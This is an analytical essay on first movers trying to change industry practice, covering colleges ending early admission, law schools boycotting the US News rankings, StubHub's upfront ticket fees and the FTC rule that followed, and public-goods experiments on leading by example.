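Harvard announced on 12 September 2006 that it would end early action, its non-binding early admission round. Its interim president, Derek Bok, said such programmes "advantage the advantaged", since students from affluent schools knew to apply early and others often didn't. William Fitzsimmons, the dean of admissions, thought even a non-binding round put off poorer students, because many confused it with the binding kind and feared they would be unable to compare financial aid offers. According to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard to eliminate early admission* (2006), the university delayed the change until the autumn of 2007 so that other colleges could do the same that year. But Harvard called this a trial of two to three years, and Fitzsimmons said it would bring early action back if it needed to "preserve the quality of our student body".

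Princeton followed Harvard the next week, and Virginia did so on 26 September. Both risked more than Harvard because their early rounds were binding. Princeton had admitted almost 49 per cent of that year's class early, according to Princeton University's *Princeton to end early admission*.

Virginia is the clearest case of influence. Its dean of admissions, Jack Blackburn, said the university had considered ending early decision for years but had hesitated to do so alone. "If Harvard had not made the change, we probably wouldn't have done it either," he said in The Hook's *UVA dumps early decision* (2006). The University of North Carolina had ended its early decision programme in 2002 and the University of Delaware had dropped early admission in June 2006, but The GW Hatchet's *More colleges dropping 'early decision' option* (2006) credits Harvard's announcement with prompting more changes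 than those two decisions combined. The University of Florida dropped its binding round the following spring (Varriale, 2007, *University of Florida to terminate early decision, alternative deadlines*).

Yale was the most likely ally. In December 2001 its president, Richard Levin, said that early admission was not benefiting students and that Yale would consider ending it if its peers did too. He said Yale would be "seriously disadvantaged" if it acted alone. He asked the Justice Department whether a joint end to early admission would break antitrust law, and he campaigned for other colleges to give it up. Annis's *Harvard Wait-Lists Admissions Reform* reported that Harvard had no plans to change anything at the time. In 2002 Yale took a smaller step by itself, replacing its binding early round with a non-binding one, and Stanford immediately did the same.

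When Harvard finally dropped early admission, Yale refused to follow. Levin said in January 2007 that the change would work only if every school gave up early admission, which he thought very unlikely. He expected "the top three or five schools" to have no early round and nearly everyone else to keep theirs. Stanford and MIT had already said they would not change, which emboldened Yale, according to the Yale Daily News. Inside Higher Ed reports that the movement lost its momentum with Yale's announcement. A year after Harvard's decision, the test-preparation company Kaplan surveyed 322 institutions. About 65 per cent had early programmes, and 99.5 per cent of those planned to keep them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Most Schools Hold Onto Early Admissions*.

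### What it cost them

When Harvard ended its early admission program, early applications to some of its rivals rose at once. In the autumn of 2007 they increased by 36 per cent at Yale, 42 per cent at Chicago and 30 per cent at Georgetown, according to The Tech's *MIT Early Applicants Increase As Harvard Stops Its Program* (2007). MIT's rose by 13 per cent, similar to its increase the year before, and Stanford expected no change. Colleges with binding early admission gained less. Early applications rose by 7 per cent at Duke and 6 per cent at Brown, and fell slightly at Penn, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Early decision applications decrease 1.5 percent* (2007).

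That pattern makes sense because a student could apply to Yale in November without giving up on Harvard in January. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's New Delayed Opening* describes a student who knew that Harvard suited him best but applied early to Yale. He said Harvard's lack of an early round "made me consider a lot of other schools more seriously."

The effect on enrolment appears in each university's yield, the share of admitted students who accept.

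| | Early round it dropped | Yield before | Yield in the first year without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Non-binding | 79.2% | about 78% |
| Princeton | Binding | 68–69% | 58.6% |
| Virginia | Binding | 51% | about 48% |

Harvard's figures date from May 2008 and come from Li (2008), *Despite elimination of early action, 78 percent of accepted students will attend*. Fitzsimmons told Li that he still expected Harvard to have lost more students to Yale than usual. Avery and Levin write that Harvard and Princeton both fell far short of their enrolment targets that year and relied heavily on their waiting lists. Princeton took 148 students from its list, according to The Daily Princetonian (2009).

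Princeton's yield fell by about ten points to 58.6 per cent, but the earlier figure included several hundred students who had promised to come. Among the other students it had admitted, only a little over half had accepted, so 58.6 per cent was a respectable result for a class in which nobody was bound. Virginia did better than it had feared. It no longer had a third of its class guaranteed, yet it enrolled slightly more students than planned, according to Virginia Magazine's *Catching Up on Getting In* (2008), and their median SAT score rose from 1,307 to 1,322.

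None of the three was short of applicants. Applications to Princeton rose by 13 per cent in the first year, according to Princeton University's *Freshman class ranks as Princeton's most diverse* (2008), and continued to rise until it was admitting only 8.8 per cent of them. (Applications were booming at many selective colleges, so dropping the early round may have had little to do with it.)

### Why they went back

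Virginia reversed first, in November 2010. Greg Roberts, by then dean of admissions, said the years without early decision had been a huge success by just about every measure and had brought in better-qualified and more diverse classes. But parents and school counsellors wanted an early option, and counsellors told him of outstanding students who had been interested in Virginia but committed early to another college. With an early round, he told Inside Higher Ed, "we may see some students we are not seeing now." The university later said it had "ceded several months of recruitment" to its peers (UVA Today, 2011).

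Harvard and Princeton both announced on 24 February 2011 that they were bringing back early admission. Harvard said that many talented students, including some of the best-prepared low-income and minority students, were choosing colleges with an early round and never considering Harvard (Harvard Gazette, *Early action returns*, 2011). Fitzsimmons added that the economic downturn had made families eager for certainty. Princeton's president, Shirley Tilghman, said that the single round had worked very well, but "we hoped other colleges and universities would do the same and they haven't". She said that some students whose first choice was Princeton were therefore applying early elsewhere (Princeton University, *Princeton to reinstate early admission program*).

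None of these universities was forced to bring back early admission. Virginia's decision was the most clearly voluntary, since its dean called the policy it was giving up a success. Harvard had said in 2006 that it would bring early admission back if necessary to preserve the quality of its students. When it did so in 2011, it offered no evidence that quality had fallen. It said only that it was missing some students it wanted, which any college that gives up a recruiting tool can say.

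Princeton had the best excuse for restoring early admission. It was losing more than Harvard, and once Harvard returned, Princeton would have been the only one of the two, Yale and Stanford without an early round. Its yield recovered to 66.7 per cent in the first year after the change and 68.7 per cent in the second, according to *Princeton May Accept Students from Waitlist for Class of 2017* (Mathacle, 2013), even though the new round was non-binding. The early round therefore added perhaps eight points to Princeton's yield. Princeton could have managed without them, since it turns away nine applicants in ten.

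The three may also have stopped too soon. Fitzsimmons said in 2007 that when a few schools make a large change, others take three to five years to respond. Harvard had promised only two or three years, and had said in advance what would make it reverse. A college thinking of following could reasonably wait to see whether Harvard would keep its policy, but waiting made Harvard more likely to reverse.

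The attempt probably did not leave students worse off than if no one had tried. Princeton and Virginia came back with non-binding rounds, so their early applicants could compare offers of financial aid. Gay Pepper, a college counsellor in Connecticut, said in Worland and Zauzmer's *After Four Year Hiatus, Early Action Admissions Policy To Return to Harvard* that the "shock wave" had led many colleges to start non-binding programmes. She gave no count, and Yale and Stanford had done so earlier. Harvard's new early pool was also more diverse than the last one before the hiatus. Black students made up 9.1 per cent of it, a rise of 61 per cent, according to Harvard Gazette's *Early Action returns* (2011).

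Some evidence points the other way. Lloyd Thacker, a critic of early admission, feared in 2010 that Virginia's reversal would encourage other colleges to admit more students early. Virginia Magazine's *UVA admissions brings back early decision* reports that Virginia restored a binding round 13 years after ending it. As of 2026, the University of Florida offers one too, according to its *Early Decision* page. The failure of 2006 probably had little to do with these decisions because they came so long afterwards.

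### Reed College on its own

Reed College, in Oregon, was the first to stop cooperating with the US News rankings, and it never resumed. US News scores colleges with a weighted formula, using data supplied mostly by the colleges. In 1995 the Wall Street Journal reported that many colleges were manipulating or inventing their numbers. Reed's president, Steven Koblik, told US News that Reed would no longer return the magazine's surveys.

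The next year, according to *Reed and the Rankings Game* (Lydgate, 2018), US News gave Reed the lowest possible score in several areas and put it in the bottom tier. A later president, Colin Diver, wrote in 2007 that the magazine had since made a more responsible attempt to estimate the missing figures. Lydgate, who writes for Reed, says the penalty continued. He reports that Robert Morse of US News told a conference in 2014 that when a college doesn't fill in the survey, the magazine sets certain key statistics at one standard deviation below the average. That would put the college behind about five in six others on those measures.

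In *A True Lie about Reed College*, three Reed students tested the college's long-standing claim that US News punished every school that refused to report. They used statistical models of the 2009 and 2019 rankings to estimate where the non-reporting colleges should have stood. They found no general penalty for refusing, but Reed was significantly under-ranked in both years. For 2019 they estimated that it belonged in 38th place, while US News had put it 90th (Lydgate 2019, *Students Find Glaring Discrepancy in US News Rankings*). The students had some interest in a result that favored Reed, but they did not confirm its claim that every holdout was punished.

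The low rank seems to have done Reed little harm. Diver wrote, in an article republished by Reed College, that applications had doubled in five years and the share admitted had halved. Reed returns students' work with long comments instead of letter grades, so it probably attracts people who care less than most about magazine rankings. Its success is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary college could do well despite a low rank.

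Few colleges tried withholding their data from US News. St. John's College, another holdout, rose sharply in the rankings after it "just sent back a survey", according to Reed College's *College Rankings Don't Add Up*. St. John's had managed for years outside the system, so its return does not seem to have been forced, and its president continued to criticise the rankings. But any college thinking of leaving could now see how much cooperating could improve its rank. In 2018, 92 per cent of the institutions that US News ranked returned its survey.

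Diver did not try to recruit other colleges. He advised them to refuse only if they were prepared to drop in rank and act alone, and not to join a group boycott just to show solidarity. That is good advice for a college that wants a clear conscience, but it would not have changed the rankings.

### The law schools' boycott

US News had ranked Yale Law School first every year since it began ranking law schools. On 16 November 2022 the school's dean, Heather Gerken, announced that Yale would stop taking part. In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report*, Gerken (2022) called the rankings "profoundly flawed" and said that some of the school's best initiatives had lowered its score. She objected mainly that the formula discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and giving need-based aid.

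Harvard Law School withdrew the same day, saying it had been considering the step for months. By 3 December, 13 law schools had left, including ten of the top 14, according to TaxProf Blog's *With Penn and University of Washington, 13 Law Schools Are Not Participating* (2022). The blog's count reached 36 on 26 January and 42 on 10 February, still a minority of the country's law schools.

US News agreed to some changes within seven weeks. After talking with more than 100 law schools, it wrote to their deans on 2 January 2023 that it would give less weight to surveys of academics, lawyers and judges, which had made up 40 per cent of a school's score. It would give more weight to results such as employment (then 18 per cent) and passing the bar exam (then 3 per cent), according to excerpts on TaxProf Blog. It would also give full credit for graduates in certain long-term fellowships funded by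 their own schools, according to ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts by most top law schools*. This addressed part of Gerken's complaint, because schools often use such fellowships to support public-interest work.

US News kept the reputation surveys but gave them less weight. It also continued to rank schools that refused to cooperate, using public data and their old survey answers, as Concord Monitor's *UNH law school said 'no thanks' to US News rankings* reports. It offered more detailed profiles to schools that did respond, which gave schools a new reason to cooperate. Gerken said the talks had "only cemented" her decision to leave, according to Yale Daily News' *U.S. News rankings to be modified, Yale Law doubles down on withdrawal*.

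Some people doubted that Yale was making a sacrifice. The Washington Free Beacon's *Before Pulling Out of Rankings, Yale Law School Took a Hit* pointed out that Yale's reputation score had fallen, and that another fall could have cost it first place. Lat's *Yale And Harvard Law To U.S. News* noted that Harvard had slipped to fourth in the latest list. Yale had always been first and could only go down, so leaving may have been convenient. Gerken's objections could still have been sincere, and whatever her motives, the schools that followed needed to know that they would not be leaving alone.

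### Why one spread and the other didn't

Two serious institutions followed Harvard within two weeks in 2006, taking real risks, so speed alone doesn't explain the difference. Most of Yale Law's direct competitors soon followed it, but only Princeton among Harvard's closest rivals did so, while Yale, Stanford and MIT refused. Harvard gave a year's notice to invite others to join, but this also gave Yale four months in which to see Stanford and MIT decline.

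Holdouts had much more to gain in 2006 than in 2022. A college that kept its early round could collect applicants in November whom Harvard and Princeton would not consider until January. A law school that kept filling in the survey after Yale stopped gained very little, because US News ranked Yale anyway. The University of Chicago's law school, ranked third, stayed in without attacking the boycott. Its dean said most of the data were already public, according to 2Civility's *Top Law Schools Opt Out of U.S. News & World Report Rankings*. For the same reason, leaving hurt a school much less in 2022 than it had hurt Reed.

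Law schools were also safer withdrawing from the rankings together. US News could put one small college in its bottom tier and few readers would notice. If it had done the same to ten of the top 14 law schools, readers would have doubted the list before the schools. David Bloomfield, an education law expert, described a "snowball effect" in which Yale "gave cover for others to withdraw", in Washington Square News' *As other top law schools boycott US News rankings, NYU stays put* (2022). So a leading law school's choice was close to a stag hunt. A college that gave up early admission got no such protection until nearly every rival had joined, because the remaining holdouts would have had more early applicants to choose from.

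Prestige protected both first movers, but it made Harvard's example less useful to others. Amy Sack, an admissions consultant, told The Harvard Crimson in 2011 that most schools "can't afford to do away with early", because they cannot count on the best students applying whatever the deadline. Law schools had a milder form of the same problem. ABA Journal's *More top law schools boycott US News rankings* reported that those just below the top 14 were reluctant to leave at first, since a good rank helped them attract students and employers. Many of the later followers, such as Gonzaga and Creighton, were much less famous than Yale, but they risked less because they left after US News had said that it would rank every school from public data and change its formula.

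The law schools that boycotted the rankings also had an easier task. They had to persuade only one magazine, and when it changed its formula, the change applied to every law school, including those that had not joined the boycott. Ending early admission would have required hundreds of colleges to give up a practice that worked for them, and many did not want to.

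## StubHub's attempt to show ticket fees upfront

When Harvard and Princeton gave up early admission, they lost applicants to rivals that kept it. StubHub, the largest American site for reselling tickets, lost buyers in much the same way after January 2014, when it began including its fees in the first price customers saw. It dropped the policy after 20 months. StubHub also ran a controlled test of what the policy cost. In 2025, a federal rule required every ticket seller to include fees in the first price shown, as StubHub had tried to do on its own.

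### Why sellers showed their fees late

Several websites often sell tickets to the same event, and sometimes the same seat, so buyers compare prices. In its 2014 advertising, StubHub pointed out that a seat listed at $88 on other sites would cost $104 with fees, according to The Big Lead's *StubHub Changes 2014 Advertised Policy, Now Adds Extra Fees*. But a buyer who compares only the first prices shown sees $88 on the other site and $104 on StubHub, and may never find out that the two seats cost the same.

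A seller that shows its full price upfront, a practice called all-in pricing, loses customers to sellers that add their fees at checkout. *“That’s the Ticket” Workshop* (2020), a Federal Trade Commission staff report, quotes an official who called this the "all-in pricing prisoner's dilemma".

### The switch and the reversal

StubHub's research had found that buyers wanted transparency, according to Marketplace's *StubHub gets snubbed after publishing full prices* (2015). The company also expected its competitors to follow, but most kept showing fees late in the purchase, according to Pollstar's *StubHub Ditches All-In Pricing*.

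Within a few months, brokers complained that their sales on StubHub had fallen by 15 to 50 per cent. One broker, Harris Rosner, told Pollstar that transparency was good for a marketplace, but that a single transparent seller "creates conditions that allow others to increase their market share." The Wall Street Journal put StubHub's loss at about 20 per cent of the resale market, according to Hypebot. StubHub declined to give figures. Its chief executive, Chris Tsakalakis, lost his job over the policy.

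The new prices were probably not the only cause. Sports Business Daily (2015) also mentions an aggressive new group of competitors. Ticketmaster was using paperless tickets to keep business away from StubHub, which had also lost millions when it failed to fill thousands of Super Bowl orders.

On 1 September 2015 StubHub went back to adding its fees at checkout, though customers could still choose to see full prices. Its new president, Scott Cutler, said this "isn't a retreat". The company said it was giving users more choice, in a statement quoted in Consumerist's *StubHub Backs Away From “All-In” Ticket Pricing* (2015). Soon afterwards, a writer for The Big Lead clicked on a $39 ticket to a Chicago Cubs game and found at checkout that it cost $49.13.

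StubHub led the industry and kept up its policy for 20 months, which made it the kind of first mover most likely to get others to follow in a stag hunt. The fact that so few did suggests that the sellers were in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The test on StubHub's customers

Before it switched back, StubHub tested showing fees late in the purchase to half of its American visitors. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020), published in *Marketing Science* in 2021, analysed the results. StubHub supplied the data, and one of the four economists had been its head of data science.

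StubHub ran the test from 19 to 31 August 2015, randomly splitting several million visitors into two halves. One half saw only the seller's price until checkout, where StubHub added a fee of about 15 per cent and any delivery charge. The other half saw the full price from the start, as before, with a notice that it included everything. Sellers could not charge the two groups different prices, so any difference in what the groups bought should come from when they saw the fee.

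| Over the ten days analysed | Late fees compared with upfront fees |
|---|---|
| Visitors who bought at least once | 14.1% more |
| Spending per visitor | 20.6% more |
| Spending per buyer | 5.4% more |
| Average price per seat | 5.7% more |
| Seats per buyer | 2.3% fewer |

Showing fees late thus brought in more buyers and also led people to choose more expensive tickets. A percentage fee is larger on a better seat, so showing it late hides more money. At 15 per cent, the hidden fee is $15 on a $100 seat and $45 on a $300 one, which makes the difference in price look $30 smaller than it is. Buyers who saw the fee late were more likely to end up in the first four rows. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28 per cent of the extra revenue to this upgrading. The true share is probably higher, because the additional buyers tended to choose cheaper seats, which lowered the average price.

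Visitors who had not yet seen the fee were more likely to click on a ticket than those shown it upfront (28 per cent against 24 per cent). When the fee appeared on the final page, only 19 per cent of them completed the purchase, compared with 33 per cent of those who had seen it from the start. But so many more of them had reached that page that sales were still higher. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for something cheaper.

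Experience did not seem to stop customers from spending more when fees came late. Visitors who had been to the site at least ten times before still spent 15 per cent more. After the whole site switched to late fees, buyers who had already met them during the test spent as much over the next three months as buyers who were new to them. Late fees also did not seem to drive customers away. Among people who bought during the test, those who had seen the fee late were slightly more likely to buy again within a year. This is bad news for a first mover that hopes customers will reward it for honesty, since StubHub's customers did not punish late fees.

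The random assignment had some flaws. StubHub tracked browsers, so the same person could be assigned to one group on a phone and the other on a laptop. Software faults also put too many visitors in the late-fee group. The economists dropped the affected visitors, about a third of the site's traffic, but got similar results when they included them.

An earlier test avoided the problem with devices. In 2012, when StubHub still added its fees late, it showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, chosen at random. Visitors were about 12 per cent less likely to buy tickets to those matches, and those who did buy chose cheaper ones. The drop in purchases narrowly missed statistical significance, and some buyers may have switched to a match that looked cheaper. Still, StubHub's managers could have had a rough idea of the cost two years before they adopted all-in pricing. They could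 have known more by January 2015, when Blake, Coey and colleagues (2015) reported in an early draft of the paper that full prices reduced the number and quality of tickets sold. If the managers knew of the 2012 result, the switch was a sacrifice made in the hope that others would follow.

### What the test leaves open

The main result implies that showing fees upfront reduced StubHub's revenue by about 17 per cent compared with showing them late. That is near the low end of the losses the brokers reported, so the larger losses may have had other causes. But the test included only people who still visited StubHub in August 2015, so it missed anyone who had already given up on the site because its prices looked high.

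The test also compared two ways of showing fees on one site while rivals went on as before, so it doesn't reveal where the missing buyers went. Someone who saw $115 on StubHub and left may have bought the same seat for $115 on a site that first listed it at $100, or may have stayed home. StubHub lost a sale to a competitor only in the first case, and only that kind of loss would disappear if every seller showed full prices.

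This affects whether the industry was in a bad equilibrium at all, as defined here. If showing fees late mostly persuades people to spend money they would otherwise have kept, sellers as a group earn more by hiding fees, and the practice is bad only for their customers. At least part of the effect is of this kind, since people who saw full prices and still bought on StubHub chose cheaper seats. Sacra's *FTC All-In Pricing Reduced StubHub Demand* estimates that the federal rule later shrank StubHub's North American resale market by about 10 per cent, but this is a rough figure from an investor research page, and there were also fewer blockbuster tours to sell that year. Sellers may have wanted a common rule for other reasons, such as fewer complaints and lawsuits, but they probably could not expect it to raise sales.

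### From StubHub's failure to a federal rule

In 2018 the advertising industry's self-regulatory body referred StubHub to the FTC for disclosing its fees late in the purchase, according to Manatt's *FTC Buys Admission to Online Ticket Sale Workshop*. In June 2019 the FTC held a workshop on the ticket market for sellers, economists and consumer groups. The keynote speaker, the economist Eric Budish, said StubHub had lost market share after it began showing fees upfront before its competitors did. StubHub's representative confirmed that it had lost business to competitors, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Every panellist who discussed fees, including those from sellers that did not yet show full prices, wanted a federal requirement to show them.

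Some states acted sooner. New York's law requiring sellers to show full ticket prices took effect in 2022. California and Minnesota then passed laws against leaving mandatory fees out of the advertised price of goods and services in general.

The FTC proposed a rule for the whole economy in November 2023 but narrowed the final version to live-event tickets and short-term lodging, such as hotels and holiday rentals. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025), which took effect on 12 May 2025, requires any advertised price to include all mandatory fees except government and shipping charges. Sellers may list fees separately, but the total must be more prominent.

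The FTC used StubHub's experience twice in arguing that hidden fees are unfair. To call a practice unfair, the agency has to show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits don't outweigh it. It cited the 2015 test and several other studies as evidence of injury, because people spend more on the same goods when fees are shown late. It cited StubHub's failed switch to upfront fees to argue that the market was unlikely to correct the problem, since "honest businesses will struggle to compete" once hidden fees have spread.

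Neither was decisive. The failed switch takes up one sentence and part of a footnote in a very long document. The FTC also relied on its own enforcement cases and on most of the 60,800 or so comments it received, and it had a working model in the rule that already made airlines advertise full fares. It would probably have regulated ticket fees even if StubHub had never tried showing them upfront. But the attempt helped to answer the obvious objection that if customers hate hidden fees, some seller should be able to win them over by dropping the practice. The FTC could point out that the largest reseller had tried this, lost business and been unable to keep it up. With the AI laws, by contrast, lawmakers copied a practice that companies were already following.

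The test made this evidence much stronger. Without it, the FTC would have had only brokers' complaints and StubHub's claim that its pricing had caused two bad years. A first mover can therefore help bring about a rule, even if no rival follows, by measuring its losses and letting outsiders publish them.

### Compliance since May 2025

StubHub, Ticketmaster and Ticketmaster's owner, Live Nation, all supported the rule in comments to the FTC. Yet on 14 May 2025, two days after the rule took effect, the FTC warned StubHub that some of its listings still left out mandatory fees. StubHub had fixed the problem by the next day, according to a statement by the FTC's chairman quoted by Mondaq.

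In April 2026 StubHub agreed to pay $10 million, mostly in refunds, to settle the case. In its complaint, quoted by Front Office Sports (2026), the FTC accused the company of having "publicly supported the FTC's fees rule while privately planning to violate it". The FTC alleged that StubHub delayed complying because the National Football League was about to publish its schedule, which brings the site some of its heaviest traffic of the year. StubHub told Hypebot that it had long supported all-in pricing, that it strongly disagreed with the FTC's view, and that the case concerned a limited number of sales over three days.

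Ticket prices can still be hard to compare even when they include fees. Backman's *StubHub ticket pricing raises questions about fairness and what concertgoers really pay* (October 2026) describes a test in which NBC News asked nine volunteers to order the same Harry Styles ticket on StubHub, and they got different prices. The FTC's rule does not prohibit changing prices as long as each one includes the mandatory fees.

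### Whether supporting a rule is cheap

From 2015 to 2025 StubHub went back to leaving fees out of the prices it first showed buyers, and for at least part of that time it asked for rules requiring all sellers to include them. These positions were consistent if the sellers were in a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike most companies that say they would welcome regulation, StubHub had first tried making the change on its own.

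The objection is that sellers give up almost nothing by offering such support. A seller that prefers to reveal fees late in the purchase can endorse a rule that may never come, get credit for it, and keep collecting the money in the meantime. Its public statements will match those of a seller that sincerely wants the rule.

Other behaviour can help show whether a company's support for a rule is sincere. A sincere supporter has reason to give regulators evidence against its own practice, and StubHub let economists publish the finding that showing fees late made its customers spend a fifth more. A sincere supporter should also want strict enforcement, because an unenforced rule leaves honest sellers at the same disadvantage as before. A participant in the FTC's workshop said that three Canadian provinces had required all-in pricing but that many sellers ignored the laws because nobody enforced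 them.

StubHub's conduct is hardest to justify after the rule took effect on 12 May 2025. Its rivals now had to show full prices too, so StubHub could no longer say that showing its fees would send customers to sites that hid theirs. Yet it took three days to comply, during one of the busiest weeks of the year. If its rivals complied on time, StubHub's tickets looked cheaper than theirs, which is the same advantage its competitors had in 2014. The delay was short and might have been technical, but StubHub had known the final rule for four months, and it complied within a day of the FTC writing to it.

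## Experiments on leading by example

Economists can test the effect of a first mover in a laboratory by having some groups play a game with one and other groups play the same game without one. History doesn't allow that comparison for Harvard and Princeton, because nobody can observe what Princeton would have done in 2006 if Harvard had kept its early round. Experimenters usually choose the first mover at random, so they measure the effect of going first rather than of having a natural leader in the group.

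### Giving when it pays to keep

Experiments usually test sacrifice with a public-goods game. *Leaders as role models and ‘belief managers’ in social dilemmas* (Gächter and Renner, 2018) uses a version in which four players each get 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a common pot. Every player, including those who put in nothing, then receives 0.4 tokens for each token in the pot. A player therefore loses 0.6 tokens on each token given, whatever the others do, so giving nothing is the dominant strategy. But the four players together receive 1.6 tokens for each token given.

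In the leader version, one player gives first and the other three see the amount before they decide. One round could go like this:

| | Leader earns | Each follower earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives anything | 20 | 20 |
| Leader gives 20, followers give nothing | 8 | 28 |
| Leader gives 20, followers give 10 each | 20 | 30 |
| Everyone gives 20 | 32 | 32 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, selfish players have no reason to follow the leader. The leader gains from contributing more only if each follower adds more than half a token for every extra token the leader contributes.

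Other experiments reverse the game to resemble pollution. In *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment*, van der Heijden and Moxnes (2000) let five players divide their tokens between a clean project and a polluting one. The polluting project earned more for the player who invested in it but took a little from everybody. Each player earned 8 if all five stayed clean and 4 if all five polluted. If only one stayed clean, that player earned nothing and the four polluters earned 6 each. Here too, a leader breaks even if each follower cuts pollution by half as much as the leader does.

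### How much followers match

Three of the best-known experiments got quite different results. In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) had the same groups play a pollution game with and without a leader. Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, and Gächter and Renner compared separate groups in public-goods games. The percentages below, taken from Eisenkopf and Kölpin's meta-analysis *Leading-by-example* (2023), are the shares of their tokens that players gave to the pot or kept out of the polluting project.

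| | Groups | Rounds | No leader | With a leader | Leaders alone | Followers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moxnes and van der Heijden | 12 of five, playing both ways | 10 | 14% | 37% | 85% | 25% |
| Güth and colleagues | 14 of four for each version | 16 | 40% | 52% | 61% | 50% |
| Gächter and Renner | 12 of four for each version | 10 | 51% | 48% | 54% | 46% |

In the pollution game, the leaders set a very good example, but followers responded only modestly, putting 13 per cent less into the polluting project than they did without a leader. The leaders did not recover all their costs. With the payoffs from van der Heijden and Moxnes's game, a response of that size would repay a leader roughly 30 per cent of what the example cost.

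Gächter and Renner found no benefit from having a leader. The difference in the table is well within what chance could produce, and with only 12 groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a gain as large as the one Güth and colleagues found.

Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled the individual decisions from 14 experiments, 11 of which also had groups without a leader. Players gave 38 per cent of their tokens in groups without a leader and 51 per cent in groups with one. Leaders gave 60 per cent and followers 48 per cent. A second meta-analysis, Eichenseer's *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (2023), likewise found that followers give about 79 per cent of what the leader gives.

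With the pooled averages, a leader in the four-player game above would earn 24.3 tokens a round, a follower 26.7, and a member of a group without a leader 24.5. Compared with having no leader, the leader would earn about the same, while each follower would earn about two tokens more. Gächter and Renner call this the "leader's curse". It helps to explain why, as Eichenseer reports, only a small proportion of players are willing to lead. When Güth and colleagues let groups choose whether to install a leader, only a minority managed it, although groups with leaders did much better.

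A leader also seems to do better by giving a lot than a little. For each extra token the leader gave, followers gave about 0.7 tokens more, above the break-even point of 0.5. But part of this correlation may come from leaders responding to followers, since leaders whose followers disappoint them tend to give less in later rounds.

The benefit of a leader may also shrink as groups get larger. One of Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates implies that a leader raises giving by about 17 percentage points in groups of three, 11 in groups of four, 6 in groups of five and nothing in groups of six. That would be discouraging for an industry with five or six leading firms, but the evidence is thin. Only two of the experiments used groups of six, and the members of those groups already gave around 70 per cent without a leader. The five-player groups in the pollution game improved more than most groups of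 three or four.

### What happens over repeated rounds

Giving usually declines during a public-goods game. In the pooled data, it fell by about one percentage point a round without a leader and by roughly half as much with one. Leaders did not cut their contributions faster than followers. The slower decline is less certain than the overall gain, because it is not statistically significant if one study is left out.

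Gächter and Renner looked for the cause of the decline by asking players in every round what they expected others to give, and paying them for accurate guesses. In the first round, followers who saw a generous leader expected more from one another and gave about as much as they expected. After that, the leader mattered less. An extra token from the leader raised a follower's estimate of the other followers' contributions by 0.37 tokens, compared with 0.52 for an extra token from each of the other followers in the previous round.

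So a leader who contributes little at first can hardly repair the damage later, and one who contributes a lot at first can't easily save a group whose followers have already disappointed one another. Gächter and Renner see this as one reason corporate cultures are hard to change. Firms deciding whether to follow a first mover may also watch the other potential followers more closely than they watch the first mover. Yale did so in 2007, when it turned down Harvard's invitation after Stanford and MIT had declined.

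The cost of setting an example also seems to matter. Van der Heijden and Moxnes varied how much leaders had to pay to set one. Followers responded more strongly to the same example if it had cost the leader more, but leaders set better examples when doing so was cheap.

Leaders raise contributions more when they have some power over the others. In Güth and colleagues' experiment, contributions rose further when the leader could exclude members from the group. Gürerk and colleagues (2018) found that the power to reward or punish individuals raised contributions more than example did, and that adding an example to that power did not raise them further. A firm has no such power over its rivals, though a regulator does.

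### When a sacrifice reveals what the leader knows

In all these games the players know what cooperation is worth. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, considers a leader who knows more than the followers do. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002) set out the model in *Leadership and Economic Theory*. A team's output is worth

V = θ(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)

where each *e* is one member's effort and θ is how much a unit of effort is worth. If the members share V equally, each gets only θ/N for a unit of effort, so all of them work less than would be best for the team.

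Suppose only the leader learns θ. She wants the others to work hard whatever its value, because she gets a share of what they produce. She therefore has a reason to announce that θ is high even when it is low, so sensible followers ignore what she says.

The leader can convince her followers by giving up something of her own for the team, which Hermalin calls sacrifice, or by working harder herself, which he calls example. When she leads by example, followers conclude that θ, the return to effort, is high only if she works harder than she would if everyone knew its value. Her extra work can leave the team better off than if θ had been public, because team members otherwise work too little.

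Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) tested the idea in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, with 192 students who played in pairs and changed partners between rounds. Each player could take 40 pence or choose a joint project that paid both players 0, 30 or 60 pence, each equally likely. The leader always knew the amount, but in some sessions the follower didn't.

If the project pays 30 pence, a player who joins alone gives up 40 to get 30, but if both join, they get 60 each. A follower who knows only the odds expects 30 pence from joining, less than the 40 he would give up, so he will refuse. If he sees the leader join, he can infer that the project pays 30 or 60, which averages 45, so he should join too. A leader who expects this will join when the project pays 30. When it pays nothing, she will stay out, because joining would lose her 40 pence even if he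 copied her.

The students played much like this. When followers could see the leader's choice but not the value of the project, total contributions were about 50 per cent higher than when they saw neither. For projects worth 30 pence, the share of leaders who joined rose from 15 to 75 per cent. When a leader joined, the follower joined too four times out of five. But when both players knew the value, letting the follower see the leader's choice had no effect on total contributions.

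This seems to favor Hermalin's explanation over the simpler one, that people return a kindness. But Meidinger and Villeval (2002), in *Leadership in Teams*, found that example worked more through reciprocity than through information, while sacrifice could serve as an honest signal. In the pooled public-goods experiments, leaders also raised contributions even when everyone knew the returns. The results probably differ partly because Potters and colleagues kept changing the pairs, while the pooled experiments kept groups together, so members could gain or lose goodwill. Firms in an industry meet the same rivals year after year, so they probably have more opportunity to reciprocate than those pairs did.

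Hermalin's mechanism also works only if the leader cannot gain by misleading its followers. The experiment met this condition, because a leader could not profit by joining a worthless project even if the follower was fooled. A firm that warns of a danger and slows down may not meet it, because the firm may profit if its rivals slow down too, whether or not the danger is real. An AI company whose shares rise when it delays a model has trouble showing that it would have lost by delaying a safe one.

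### Getting out of a low-effort trap

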